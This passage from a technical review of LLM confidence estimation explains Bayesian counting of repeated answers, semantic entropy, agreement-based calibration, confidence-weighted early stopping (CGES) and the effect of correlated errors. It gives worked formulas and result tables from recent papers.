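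The likely reason is that the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, despite belonging to a separate category. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, confidence followed consistency too. They also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the training data. The further away a question was, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

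In their interpretation, the model learns to detect how settled its own answer is, which works on any subject, and learns how well it does on particular kinds of question, which helps only with similar ones. Detecting how settled an answer is does not distinguish a firmly held false belief from a true one. The models were small and answered without reasoning first, so a large reasoning model might do better, for instance by finding a contradiction while checking its work.

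*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that, in all twelve settings it tested, agreement among repeated answers was positively correlated with the majority answer being right. No correlation was above 0.6, so a user who accepted every answer with high agreement would still accept many wrong ones.

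## Counting repeated answers: Beta and Dirichlet estimates

Suppose a model answers a question, then answers it ten more times, and nine of those ten answers match the first. The simplest Bayesian treatment estimates θ, the probability that any one attempt gives that first answer. For a given θ, the probability of nine matches and one mismatch is proportional to θ⁹(1 − θ). A uniform prior treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand, so the posterior has the same shape and is a Beta(10, 2) distribution. Its mean is 10/12 ≈ 0.83, and 95% of its probability lies between about 0.59 and 0.98.

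More generally, m matches in n attempts turn a Beta(a, b) prior into Beta(a + m, b + n − m), with mean (a + m)/(a + b + n). The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), has the same effect as adding one match and one mismatch to the data, which keeps small samples from giving extreme estimates. For example, ten matches out of ten give a mean of 0.92, not 1. More samples narrow the 95% credible interval, which is about 0.39 wide for 9 matches out of 10 and 0.12 wide for 90 out of 100.

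For this calculation, the user must fix the answer before counting. If the user draws ten answers and then picks the most frequent one, its share tends to overstate θ, because this choice favors answers that came up often by luck.

### Answer frequency and truth

The posterior describes how often the model gives the answer, not whether the answer is true. For the model that names Sydney as Australia's capital, more samples would only give a more precise estimate of how often it makes that mistake. θ also depends on the sampling temperature. Near 0, a model gives the same answer almost every time, so θ approaches 1 even though the model itself has not changed.

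To infer from an answer's frequency whether it is true, we need data on how often answers with that level of agreement are right. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, collected five answers to each of 130 prompts from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The prompts were school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions with a checkable requirement, such as writing a sentence without digits. The table is calculated from the paper's error counts for the majority answer.

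| Five answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 381 | 40 | 0.90 |
| Not all the same | 38 | 61 | 0.38 |
| All | 419 | 101 | 0.81 |

The samples were unanimous for 91% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so unanimity has a likelihood ratio of 2.3 and raises the odds of being right from 4.1 to 9.5. Disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.15, which divides the odds by nearly 7. Disagreement is therefore much stronger evidence of an error than unanimity is of a right answer.

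These ratios depend on the mixture of tasks. The entropy of the five answers had an AUROC of 0.66 on the multiple-choice questions, 0.68 on the mathematics problems and 0.96 on the instructions. The last figure is inflated because, for the instructions, the researchers treated passing or failing the check as the "answer" to be counted, which already reveals whether the response was right.

### More than two possible answers

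With more than two possible answers, the Dirichlet distribution takes the place of the Beta. Suppose there are K possible answers and answer j appears c_j times in N samples. A symmetric Dirichlet prior adds the same number α to every count, and the posterior mean for answer j is

(α + c_j)/(Kα + N).

For a four-option question with counts of 7, 2, 1 and 0, setting α = 1 gives probabilities of 0.57, 0.21, 0.14 and 0.07. The last option gets some probability even though it never appeared. Setting α = 0.1 gives 0.68, 0.20, 0.11 and 0.01, which are closer to the raw shares.

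The number of possible answers, K, can affect the estimate more than the data do. With α = 1, nine identical answers out of ten give that answer a posterior mean of 0.83 if K is 2, but 0.33 if K is 20. A multiple-choice question fixes K, but for free-text answers nobody knows K in advance, and someone must decide which answers count as the same before counting them.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy deals with the second problem by counting meanings instead of texts. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it as three steps: sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language model can judge. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would form one group as answers to where the Eiffel Tower is.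 If p(m) is the probability that an answer has meaning m, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p(m) ln p(m).

This entropy is 0 if every answer has the same meaning, and it grows as the answers spread over more meanings. The plain estimator replaces p(m) with the share of samples in each group, so counts of 7, 2 and 1 give 0.80. The estimate is crude when there are few samples. With two, it can only be 0 if they match or 0.69 if they don't. Ten samples are a common choice, but they take ten times as much compute per question as a single answer.

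Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, get more out of a few samples by treating the entropy itself as uncertain. They start from the Dirichlet posterior over the meanings. Every set of probabilities p(m) has an entropy, so the posterior over probabilities implies a posterior over entropies. If K is known, its mean is

expected entropy = ψ(Kα + N + 1) − Σ (α + c_j)/(Kα + N) × ψ(α + c_j + 1),

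where ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. With K = 2 and α = 1, two matching answers give an expected entropy of 0.46, and ten matching answers give 0.25. The plain estimator gives 0 in both cases, as if two matches were as convincing as ten.

The full method also uses the token probability of each sampled text, so it is not a black-box method. If the model wrote "Paris" with probability 0.6 and "It's Paris" with probability 0.2, their shared meaning must have a probability of at least 0.8. The estimator uses random simulation to average the entropy over only the sets of probabilities that satisfy such bounds, which takes very little computation compared with generating another answer. Even a single sample can then be informative. If its text has a probability of 0.95 and only two meanings are possible, the entropy is at most 0.20.

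### Unseen meanings and the number of samples

The estimator still needs K, the number of possible meanings. Ciosek and colleagues put a prior on it, using the numbers of meanings found in a separate set of training questions. Once some meanings have appeared for a new question, the method rules out any smaller K, computes the expected entropy for each remaining value and averages the results by their probabilities. The variance has two parts:

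Var(entropy) = average variance for a given K + variance of the expected entropy across values of K.

A question therefore stays uncertain if the samples are few or if different values of K would lead to different conclusions.

This variance also determines when to stop. The method keeps sampling until the variance falls below a chosen threshold, so easy questions use few samples and hard ones use more. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its explanation makes the intention clear.)

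Ciosek and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral Small 24B on four question sets, using 200 questions per set for the prior and 800 for testing. The table gives each entropy estimate's AUROC at fixed numbers of samples, averaged over the twelve pairings of model and question set.

| Estimate of semantic entropy | 2 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, from counts | 0.677 | 0.765 |
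| From the sampled texts' probabilities | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Bayesian | 0.749 | 0.781 |

The Bayesian estimate beat the plain one in all twelve pairings, but its average advantage fell from about 0.07 with two samples to less than 0.02 with five. The middle row suggests that access to token probabilities explains only a small part of the gain. Overall, the Bayesian estimate needed 59% as many samples as the plain one to reach the same AUROC.

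That saving leaves out the computation needed to learn the prior, for which the researchers had 100 samples per training question. The training and test questions came from the same sets, so the prior might fit a new kind of question less well. Signals that take less computation sometimes did better. With two samples from Mistral on Natural Questions, the true-or-false method had an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.705 for the Bayesian estimate.

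An expected entropy is also not a probability of being right. Platt scaling could turn it into one, but that would require labelled answers. Ciosek and colleagues tested only how well expected entropy separates right answers from wrong ones.

McCabe and colleagues estimate the number of unseen meanings without training questions, using a method that ecologists apply to unseen species. If many meanings have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared at all. With k meanings in n samples, f of which appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of the total number is

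kn/(n − f).

Counts of 6, 2, 1 and 1 give 4 × 10/8 = 5, so one meaning is probably missing. The formula is undefined when every sample has a different meaning, because n − f is then 0. The researchers therefore combine it with a second estimate based on how similar the answers are.

They compared estimates from ten samples with a reference value from 100 samples, using five open models and four question sets. The plain estimator was usually too low. On biomedical questions its mean squared error was 1.64–2.04, and their correction reduced it to 0.69–0.83. The correction had the lowest error in all twenty pairings of model and question set. A follow-up, *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026), finds that such corrections help mainly at the smallest sample sizes, as was true of the Bayesian estimator.

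### Three ways to turn samples into a confidence

Entropy is only one way to summarise a set of answers. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, compared three measures, all of which can serve directly as a confidence:

- Agreement is the share of the most frequent answer.
- Entropy-based consistency applies Yax and colleagues' formula for output consistency, 1 − H/ln(M), to the sampled answers, with M as the number of distinct answers.
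- The first–second gap is the share of the most frequent answer minus the share of the runner-up.

The measures can rank the same questions differently. Suppose two questions each have ten distinct answers, and the top answer has a 50% share on both. On the first question the runner-up has 49%, and on the second the other nine answers are equally common. Agreement is 0.50 for both questions, but the gap is 0.01 on the first and 0.44 on the second, while entropy-based consistency is 0.67 on the first and 0.22 on the second. The rankings differ because the gap shrinks as the runner-up's share approaches the top answer's, while entropy-based consistency falls as the responses spread more evenly over many answers.

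The researchers sampled 40 answers per question from eleven models on nine reasoning datasets. These are some of the average Brier scores, next to the best score from stated confidence, token probability or the true-or-false method where they tested those methods.

| Model | Agreement | Entropy | Gap | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.154 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.221 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.271 |
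| Codex | 0.151 | 0.175 | 0.159 | 0.179 |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.154 | 0.182 | 0.165 | 0.252 |
| Olmo 7B, tuned on human feedback | 0.268 | 0.253 | 0.259 | 0.523 |

Counting answers beat the alternatives for every model, but the Olmo models' Brier scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get. Sampling at all mattered more than which of the three measures was used. Lyu and colleagues recommend agreement for models without training on human feedback, and entropy or the gap for models with it. The evidence for that rule is thin, since only one pair of Olmo models isolates the effect of human feedback. In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, three to five samples gave much of the benefit, and the Brier score usually stopped improving after 15 to 20.

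*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* reports a similar advantage for the on-device model whose stated confidence was worse than random. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC 0.19 higher than the best single-response signal on factual questions and 0.11 higher on reasoning problems.

### Learning agreement from pairs of answers

Sampling every question many times often takes too much compute. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) proposes a method, BASC, that needs only one response per question once it is in use. Beforehand, the user collects pairs of responses to other questions and records whether the responses in each pair agree, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

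One pair gives little information about a single question, since a match moves a uniform prior only to a mean of 0.67. But across many questions with similar token probabilities, the share of matching pairs estimates the average agreement rate at that level. BASC fits isotonic regression to these matches and uses the curve to convert a new response's token probability into an expected agreement rate. A second version first trains a small model to predict agreement from the language model's internal state, which gives a better ranking.

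Zollo and colleagues prove that the resulting confidence becomes calibrated to agreement as the number of questions grows. For correctness they can only give a bound:

calibration error for correctness ≤ calibration error for agreement + average gap between agreement and correctness.

Here the gap is computed among answers with the same confidence. More data shrinks the first term on the right but does not change the second.

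The experiments covered 36 pairings of model and dataset, using nine open reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters and datasets of mathematics and factual questions.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.281 | 0.635 |
| Token probability of the whole response | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 |
| BASC from token probability | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 |
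| BASC with a learned score (5 responses per training question) | 0.084 | 0.159 | 0.708 |
| Same approach trained on correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 |

Agreement with 100 samples had a higher ECE than either version of BASC but by far the best Brier score, because it separated right answers from wrong ones much better. It even beat the method trained on correctness labels, which used only one response per test question. Its ECE was 0.037 on mathematics but 0.144 on factual questions.

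Direct counting also worked better on new questions. BASC fitted to token probabilities on one mathematics dataset and applied to another had an average ECE of 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the uncorrected probabilities. Agreement among 100 samples, which requires no fitting, had an ECE of 0.035.

### When the samples repeat a mistake

Agreement can be high because the model makes the same mistake every time. In Arana and colleagues' test, 40 of the 101 wrong answers were unanimous. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Tan and colleagues isolated such cases by drawing fifteen samples per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors on which the samples varied, but 0.46 for errors that all the samples shared. A better entropy estimator would not help with the shared errors, because the true entropy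 on those questions is close to 0.

Althoubi's own experiment tested whether reasoning makes shared errors more common. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning stage, using the same weights, so switching it on and off isolates its effect. For each question, Althoubi computed the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers are identical:

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1)/(n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number that give the particular answer a. Six wrong answers split 4, 1 and 1 have a C of 12/30 = 0.4.

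Reasoning raised the average C in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro, C rose from 0.59 to 0.77. With reasoning, the models also made errors on fewer and harder questions, which alone could have raised C. But C still rose on the questions where a model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning, in all nine comparisons that had enough of these questions.

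If wrong answers agree more often, agreement has a lower likelihood ratio, other things being equal. Reasoning also makes the model right more often, which raises the prior odds, so a unanimous answer may still deserve more confidence. But a conversion from agreement to confidence fitted with reasoning off may be wrong when reasoning is on.

Althoubi also cites an audit by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the graduate-level science questions where its agreement was above 0.8. The exact figure is uncertain because the audit did not log model versions. Some of that agreement came from the position of the options. Shuffling them reduced the majority answer's accuracy from 0.50 to 0.29. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), which describes the same audit, notes that confident errors recur across providers, so asking a model from another company is only a partial remedy.

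### When several answers are right

Agreement can also be low when the model is right. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give an example with 20 samples per question. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model says acetaminophen 18 times, so agreement is 0.9. Asked to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache, it says acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times. Both answers are correct, so the model is again right in 18 of 20 samples, but acetaminophen gets a confidence of only 0.3. More samples would make the estimate of agreement more precise, but not a better estimate of the probability that the answer is correct.

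The researchers built a set of 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. Questions with different numbers of answers share templates, such as asking for one person who won a given award between two years. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Right answers | Accuracy | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 40.2% |
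| 6 | 61.7% | 35.9% |

Agreement was close to accuracy when there was one right answer and 26 points below it when there were six. Average agreement fell by 15 points in the larger model but by only 6 in the 8-billion-parameter model, probably because the smaller model has learned fewer of the alternatives. Confidence from the true-or-false method, which scores one answer at a time, fell by only 4 points in the larger model, but the method was worse than agreement at separating right answers from wrong ones.

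Mixing question types also harms discrimination, because a right answer to a question with six right answers can get less confidence than a wrong answer to a question with only one. The AUROC of agreement fell from 0.80 on single-answer questions to 0.75 on the full mixture. This may also help explain why, in Zollo and colleagues' tests of Qwen3 models, agreement had an AUROC of 0.89 on TriviaQA but 0.72 on WebQuestions, which includes questions with several right answers.

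Wang and colleagues add up the token probabilities of the sampled texts, because the shares of the answers always sum to 1. The sum of token probabilities is high if the model concentrates on a few answers, even if they differ, and low if it spreads its probability over many texts, most of which never appear in the sample. Using this sum raised AUROC on the full mixture only slightly, from 0.753 to 0.767, and left it almost unchanged on single-answer questions. The sum would also be high for a model that alternates between two wrong answers.

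## Combining sampled answers with their confidence scores

Counting gives every sampled answer one vote, regardless of the model's confidence in it. *CGES* (Confidence-Guided Early Stopping; Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) gives more weight to answers with higher confidence and uses the resulting posterior to decide when to stop sampling. The method needs a confidence C for each sample, which came from token probabilities or a reward model's scores in the paper's tests.

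### From confidences to a posterior

Suppose a question has K candidate answers. Each sample multiplies the score of its own answer by the sample's confidence, C, and the score of every other candidate by (1 − C)/(K − 1), an equal share of the remaining probability. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the posterior.

Take a question with four options. Two samples say A with a confidence of 0.6, and one says B with a confidence of 0.9.

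| Candidate | First sample (A, 0.6) | Second sample (A, 0.6) | Third sample (B, 0.9) | Score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.033 | 0.0120 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.9 | 0.0160 | 0.55 |
| Each other option | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.033 | 0.0006 | 0.02 |

B wins although A has more votes. Ordinary weighted voting, which adds the confidences up, would choose A by 1.2 to 0.9. CGES multiplies instead, and each sample changes the odds of its own answer against any rival by a factor of

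C(K − 1)/(1 − C).

This factor is 4.5 at a confidence of 0.6 and 27 at 0.9, so one sample at 0.9 outweighs two at 0.6, which together give 20.25. A confidence of 1/K gives a factor of 1, so the sample adds no evidence. If all samples have the same confidence above 1/K, the most frequent answer always wins. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that majority voting is the best rule when all voters are equally accurate, so any improvement over counting has to come from differences in confidence between samples.

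After each sample, the method recomputes the posterior and stops if a candidate's posterior has passed a chosen threshold. In the example, the leading posterior is 0.60 after one sample, 0.87 after two and 0.55 after three. With a threshold of 0.85, sampling would have stopped after two samples and returned A. If the sample for B had come first, sampling would have stopped after that one sample and returned B.

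For free-text answers, K is unknown, so the implementation uses the number of distinct answers seen so far, plus one to cover all unseen answers. It recomputes all the scores when a new answer appears.

### Four assumptions and a guarantee

The scores are true posterior probabilities if four things hold:

1. For a given question, the samples are independent draws from one fixed distribution of answers and confidences.
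2. Every candidate is equally likely to be correct before sampling starts.
3. At confidence C, the model gives the correct answer with probability C and each wrong answer with probability (1 − C)/(K − 1).
4. The distribution of confidences is the same whichever candidate is correct. (Right answers can still have higher confidence than wrong ones.)

Under these assumptions, Aghazadeh and colleagues prove that when a candidate reaches the threshold, the probability that it is wrong is at most one minus the threshold, or 5% for a threshold of 0.95. Stopping as soon as a candidate reaches the threshold doesn't break the guarantee, because the score is the correct posterior after every sample. No other rule that uses the same answers and confidences could reach that level of certainty sooner. If the sampling budget runs out first, the method returns the leading candidate without this guarantee.

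Real confidences don't satisfy the third assumption, so the researchers also ask what happens without the last two. The answer depends on a quantity they call drift. Let

ℓ(C) = ln(C(K − 1)/(1 − C)),

the logarithm of the factor above. For a particular wrong answer, a sample contributes ℓ(C) if it gives the correct answer, −ℓ(C) if it gives that wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. The drift is the average contribution. If it is positive against every wrong answer, the correct answer's score approaches 1 as the samples accumulate. If it is negative against any of them, the correct answer's score approaches 0.

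Suppose a model answers a four-option question correctly in 30% of samples, with a confidence of 0.9, and gives a particular wrong answer in 50%, with a confidence of 0.6. The log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one then drift by an average of 0.3 × 3.30 − 0.5 × 1.50 = 0.24 per sample, so the method eventually favors the correct answer even though the model gives it less often. If the wrong answer's confidence were 0.75, the drift would be −0.11, and more sampling would increase the method's confidence in the wrong answer.

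Rough confidence scores can be enough to find the right answer in the long run, but the error guarantee no longer holds. A score of 0.95 may not mean a 95% chance of being correct, so the threshold only sets the tradeoff between accuracy and computation.

Even the direction of a confidence signal can change when reasoning is turned on. Althoubi fitted a weighted combination of six signals to predict which answers were right. For Qwen3-8B, the answer's token probability had a positive weight with reasoning off and a negative weight with reasoning on, perhaps because the probability after reasoning mostly measures how strongly the reasoning has committed the model to an answer.

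### Results on five benchmarks

Aghazadeh and colleagues tested CGES with two 7-billion-parameter models and up to 16 samples per question. The table shows the version of CGES that needed the fewest model calls on average. This version calculates the confidence score for each response as the mean probability of the least likely 10% of its tokens.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, majority of 16 | Accuracy, CGES | Calls, CGES |
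|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.2% | 94.1% | 2.4 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 81.2% | 81.0% | 4.9 |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition mathematics) | 77.3% | 77.7% | 5.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 62.1% | 61.9% | 8.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.0% | 47.9% | 12.4 |

The average number of calls fell from 16.0 to 6.7, and average accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of majority voting. Nearly all of the accuracy loss came from GPQA, where the method also reduced calls the least.

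The accuracies match closely partly because of how the researchers chose the thresholds. For each benchmark, they reported the lowest threshold whose accuracy came within 0.2 points of majority voting's, or the highest one they tried if none did. Choosing a threshold this way for new questions requires labelled answers, and the paper suggests that 50 to 100 might be enough.

Much of the reduction in calls also comes from stopping early, with or without confidence scores. Adaptive-Consistency, an older method that stops when a Beta posterior over the vote counts shows that the majority is stable, used 8.6 calls with about the same average accuracy. Using confidence therefore cut about two more calls, and that comparison favors CGES because Adaptive-Consistency kept its original settings. Early stopping has to draw samples one after another, whereas majority voting can draw all 16 at once.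 CGES cut the time per question from 46 seconds to 24 when the hardware ran one call at a time, but it might be slower than majority voting for a user who can run many calls in parallel.

The number of calls the method saves depends on discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The reward model's scores had an ECE of 0.05 on both MATH-500 and GPQA, but an AUROC of 0.95 on MATH-500 and 0.69 on GPQA. With the same threshold, the method saved 71% of the calls on MATH-500 and 13% on GPQA. On GPQA, the scores stayed close to the overall accuracy whether or not the answer was right.

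These ECE figures measure the calibration of the confidence scores that CGES takes as input. Aghazadeh and colleagues report no reliability diagram, ECE or Brier score for the posterior it outputs. Their experiments support CGES as a way to save computation, but don't test whether answers with a posterior of 0.95 are right 95% of the time.

### Confident minorities

Using confidence lets a confident minority of answers beat an unsure majority, as B did in the worked example, but this seems to rarely help in practice. No token-probability signal made CGES more accurate than majority voting by more than chance could explain. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the confidences, enough to obscure most of the information in them, lowered accuracy by only about 2 to 5 points on GSM8K and MATH-500.

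Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations beat plain majority voting after a correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The seven methods add weights instead of multiplying likelihoods as CGES does, so the study doesn't test CGES directly. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that weighting votes by token probability often did worse than plain voting in Qwen3 models.

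Some evidence does favor weighting votes by confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) drew 16 samples per question from GPT-4.1 nano on eight classification tasks and asked for a confidence with each answer. Weighted voting beat majority voting, and scores from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found larger gains from weighting after training a model's confidence to follow the correctness of its reasoning. Both results fit the drift condition, since weighting helps only if right answers get higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question. A confidence signal can fail to do this even if it separates easy questions from hard ones very well.

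### Five copies of one mistake

A more serious problem is that CGES can give probabilities that are too high because it treats each sample as independent evidence. Suppose five samples on a four-option question all give the same answer with a confidence of 0.8. Each sample multiplies the odds of that answer over any other option by 12, so together they multiply them by 12⁵, or about 249,000, and the posterior is 0.99999. But if the model would repeat a misconception every time it saw the question, the last four samples add almost nothing to the first, and the probability should stay close to 0.8.

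Good calibration of the individual confidences doesn't prevent this. Imagine two models that always state a confidence of 0.8 and are right 80% of the time:

- The first gives the right answer in 80% of samples on every question, and its errors are scattered.
- The second gives the right answer every time on 80% of questions and the same wrong answer every time on the other 20%.

Both models are perfectly calibrated. Five identical answers from the first model are almost certainly right, while the second model gives five identical answers to every question and is right 80% of the time. CGES returns 0.99999 in both cases, but its third assumption holds only for the first model. That assumption requires the confidence to match the success rate on each question, whereas calibration requires a match only on average across questions.

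The audit of GPT-4.1 in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* shows how large the resulting error can be. At least 40 of 50 samples agreed in 77% of the GPQA results, but the majority answer was wrong in nearly half of those cases. Suppose every sample had a modest confidence of 0.6, and 40 samples gave one answer while the other ten all gave the same alternative. CGES would calculate odds of 4.5³⁰ to 1, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ to 1, in favor of the majority answer, whereas the observed odds were close to even.

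### Conditional independence

Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent. Two pieces of evidence E₁ and E₂ are conditionally independent given a hypothesis H if

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H).

The assumption is that once we know whether H is true, E₁ gives us no further information about E₂. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) states this assumption explicitly for questions with two possible answers. Each vote from a judge with accuracy a then adds ln(a/(1 − a)) to the log-odds of the answer it supports, which is the CGES rule with K = 2.

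Samples from one model are independent if we hold the problem fixed, but their correctness is correlated across a set of problems that vary in difficulty. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 samples for each of 500 mathematics problems, drawn from Llama 3.2 1B in each of five sessions. Across the whole set, the correctness of two samples on the same problem had a correlation of 0.40, almost all of which came from differences in difficulty between problems. The correlation that remained for a fixed problem was about 0.0007. We should expect it to be near zero because the model draws each sample afresh.

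CGES's first assumption is therefore sound. But Bayes' rule needs the likelihood of the samples given which answer is correct, and the user doesn't know whether the model has a misconception about the question. A misconception would affect every sample. If the first sample is wrong, the model is more likely to have one, so the second sample is more likely to be wrong too.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested this explanation by estimating a fixed set of answer preferences for each question from separate runs, then simulating independent votes from those preferences. The simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement among wrong answers in five open-weight models. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81–93% on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 data came from many people who wrote their own prompts, so differences between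 runs might explain the remaining agreement.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured the dependence in the form that matters for Bayes' rule. Seven open-weight models judged whether a response agreed with a reference answer, ten times per item. The researchers then computed the correlation ρ between judgments separately for items with right and with wrong responses. It was between 0.50 and 0.93 on the main set. The effective number of independent samples among n correlated ones is

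n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

so ten judgments were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. This number can never exceed 1/ρ. For Qwen3-32B, going from ten judgments to twenty would raise it only from 1.34 to 1.37.

On these data, when a model assumed that repeated judgments were independent, its 95% intervals for the rate at which the judge accepted wrong responses missed the true value in all 42 settings. Repeated judgments tend to be unanimous, and under that assumption, unanimity indicates that the judge is almost never wrong. These were yes-or-no judgments, so the correlations might be lower for questions with many possible answers.

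Varying the source of the samples has had limited benefit. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that assigning different reasoning strategies to different attempts at competition mathematics didn't improve the vote. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. The two results concern different tasks, and Tan and colleagues counted only errors that both models repeated every time, which is a much stricter test than both being wrong on the same item.

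### Tempering

One remedy is to weaken the evidence before combining it. Tempering raises each likelihood to a power λ between 0 and 1. A natural choice is

λ = n_eff/n = 1/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

so that n correlated samples have the weight of n_eff independent ones.

For the five identical answers at 0.8, Qwen3-32B's correlation of 0.72 gives an n_eff of 1.29. The odds against each rival become 12^1.29, or about 25 to 1, and the posterior is 0.89 instead of 0.99999. With the seven models' correlations under the same prompt, the posterior would range from 0.84 to 0.95. Even an unlimited number of identical answers at 0.8 would raise the posterior only to 0.91 with Qwen3-32B's correlation, so a rule to stop sampling at 0.95 would never take effect.

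Zhang and Martinez use a fuller remedy, which gives each item its own rate of positive judgments, drawn from a Beta distribution, and averages the likelihood over the possible rates. With two possible answers and the same correlation, this kind of model gives a posterior of 0.861 for five matching answers, each with a confidence of 0.8. Tempering is accurate in this case, giving 0.857, while the independent product gives 0.999. On their main set, the fuller model's 95% intervals for false acceptance covered the true value in 90% of settings, but they were about twelve times as wide as the independence model's. On a harder set, coverage was only 57%, mostly because some judges accepted wrong responses at least as often as right ones.

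Tempering with a single λ doesn't change which answer scores highest, because it preserves the order of the scores. It also can't identify the questions on which the model has a misconception. It lowers the posterior on every question by the same rule, including those where five matching answers were strong evidence.

### Recalibration

The other remedy is to ignore the assumptions and fit a correction, such as Platt scaling, to the final posteriors using questions with known answers. With two candidates and equal priors, tempering multiplies the posterior log-odds by λ, which is the same as Platt scaling with a slope of λ and no shift. But Platt scaling learns the slope from outcomes, so it doesn't require an estimate of ρ.

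Recalibration can also happen before the votes are combined. *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) fits the weight of each vote on labelled questions instead of using raw reward-model scores, with 1,000 questions for one mathematics set and 100 for another. Fitting the weights can correct a signal that tends to favour wrong answers, which tempering can't. It doesn't make the samples independent, so the final posterior would still need correction.

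Applying a correction fitted on one model to another is risky, as it is with single confidence scores. Althoubi trained a combination of six signals on Gemma 3 and applied it to Olmo 3, where its ECE was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a combination trained on Olmo 3. The right correction probably also varies with the number of samples, because dependence between samples inflates the posterior more as identical answers accumulate.

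Early stopping makes recalibration harder because every answer accepted early has a posterior between the threshold and 1. If 70% of those answers are right, recalibration will move nearly all of their posteriors to about 0.7, making the forecast nearly constant. The number of samples used might help to distinguish between the answers. If an answer took twelve samples, some of them usually disagreed, but its CGES posterior can be just as high as if it had taken two.

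## Combining stated confidence from several prompts

A user who sees only text lacks the scores that CGES used in its tests, but can ask for a stated confidence with every sample. However, a model that writes 95 for most questions will usually write 95 again. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, therefore vary the request. They ask each question five times, with prompts that push the stated confidence down or up:

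- The very cautious prompt warns the model against giving a wrong answer with high confidence and tells it to give low confidence to almost every answer.
- The cautious prompt contains only the warning.
- The neutral prompt just asks for an answer and a confidence.
- The confident prompt warns against giving a right answer with low confidence.
- The very confident prompt adds that almost every answer should get high confidence.

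The cautious prompts can shift stated confidence much more than the confident ones. On seven datasets, the "very cautious" prompt lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence by 15 to 26 points, while the "very confident" prompt changed it by between −0.7 and +5.4 points. The "confident" prompt lowered it slightly on all seven. A stated confidence of 80% therefore means something different under each prompt, and a prompt's name doesn't reliably indicate how it will shift confidence.

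SteerConf combines the five replies with a fixed formula:

confidence = μ × A × 1/(1 + d/μ),

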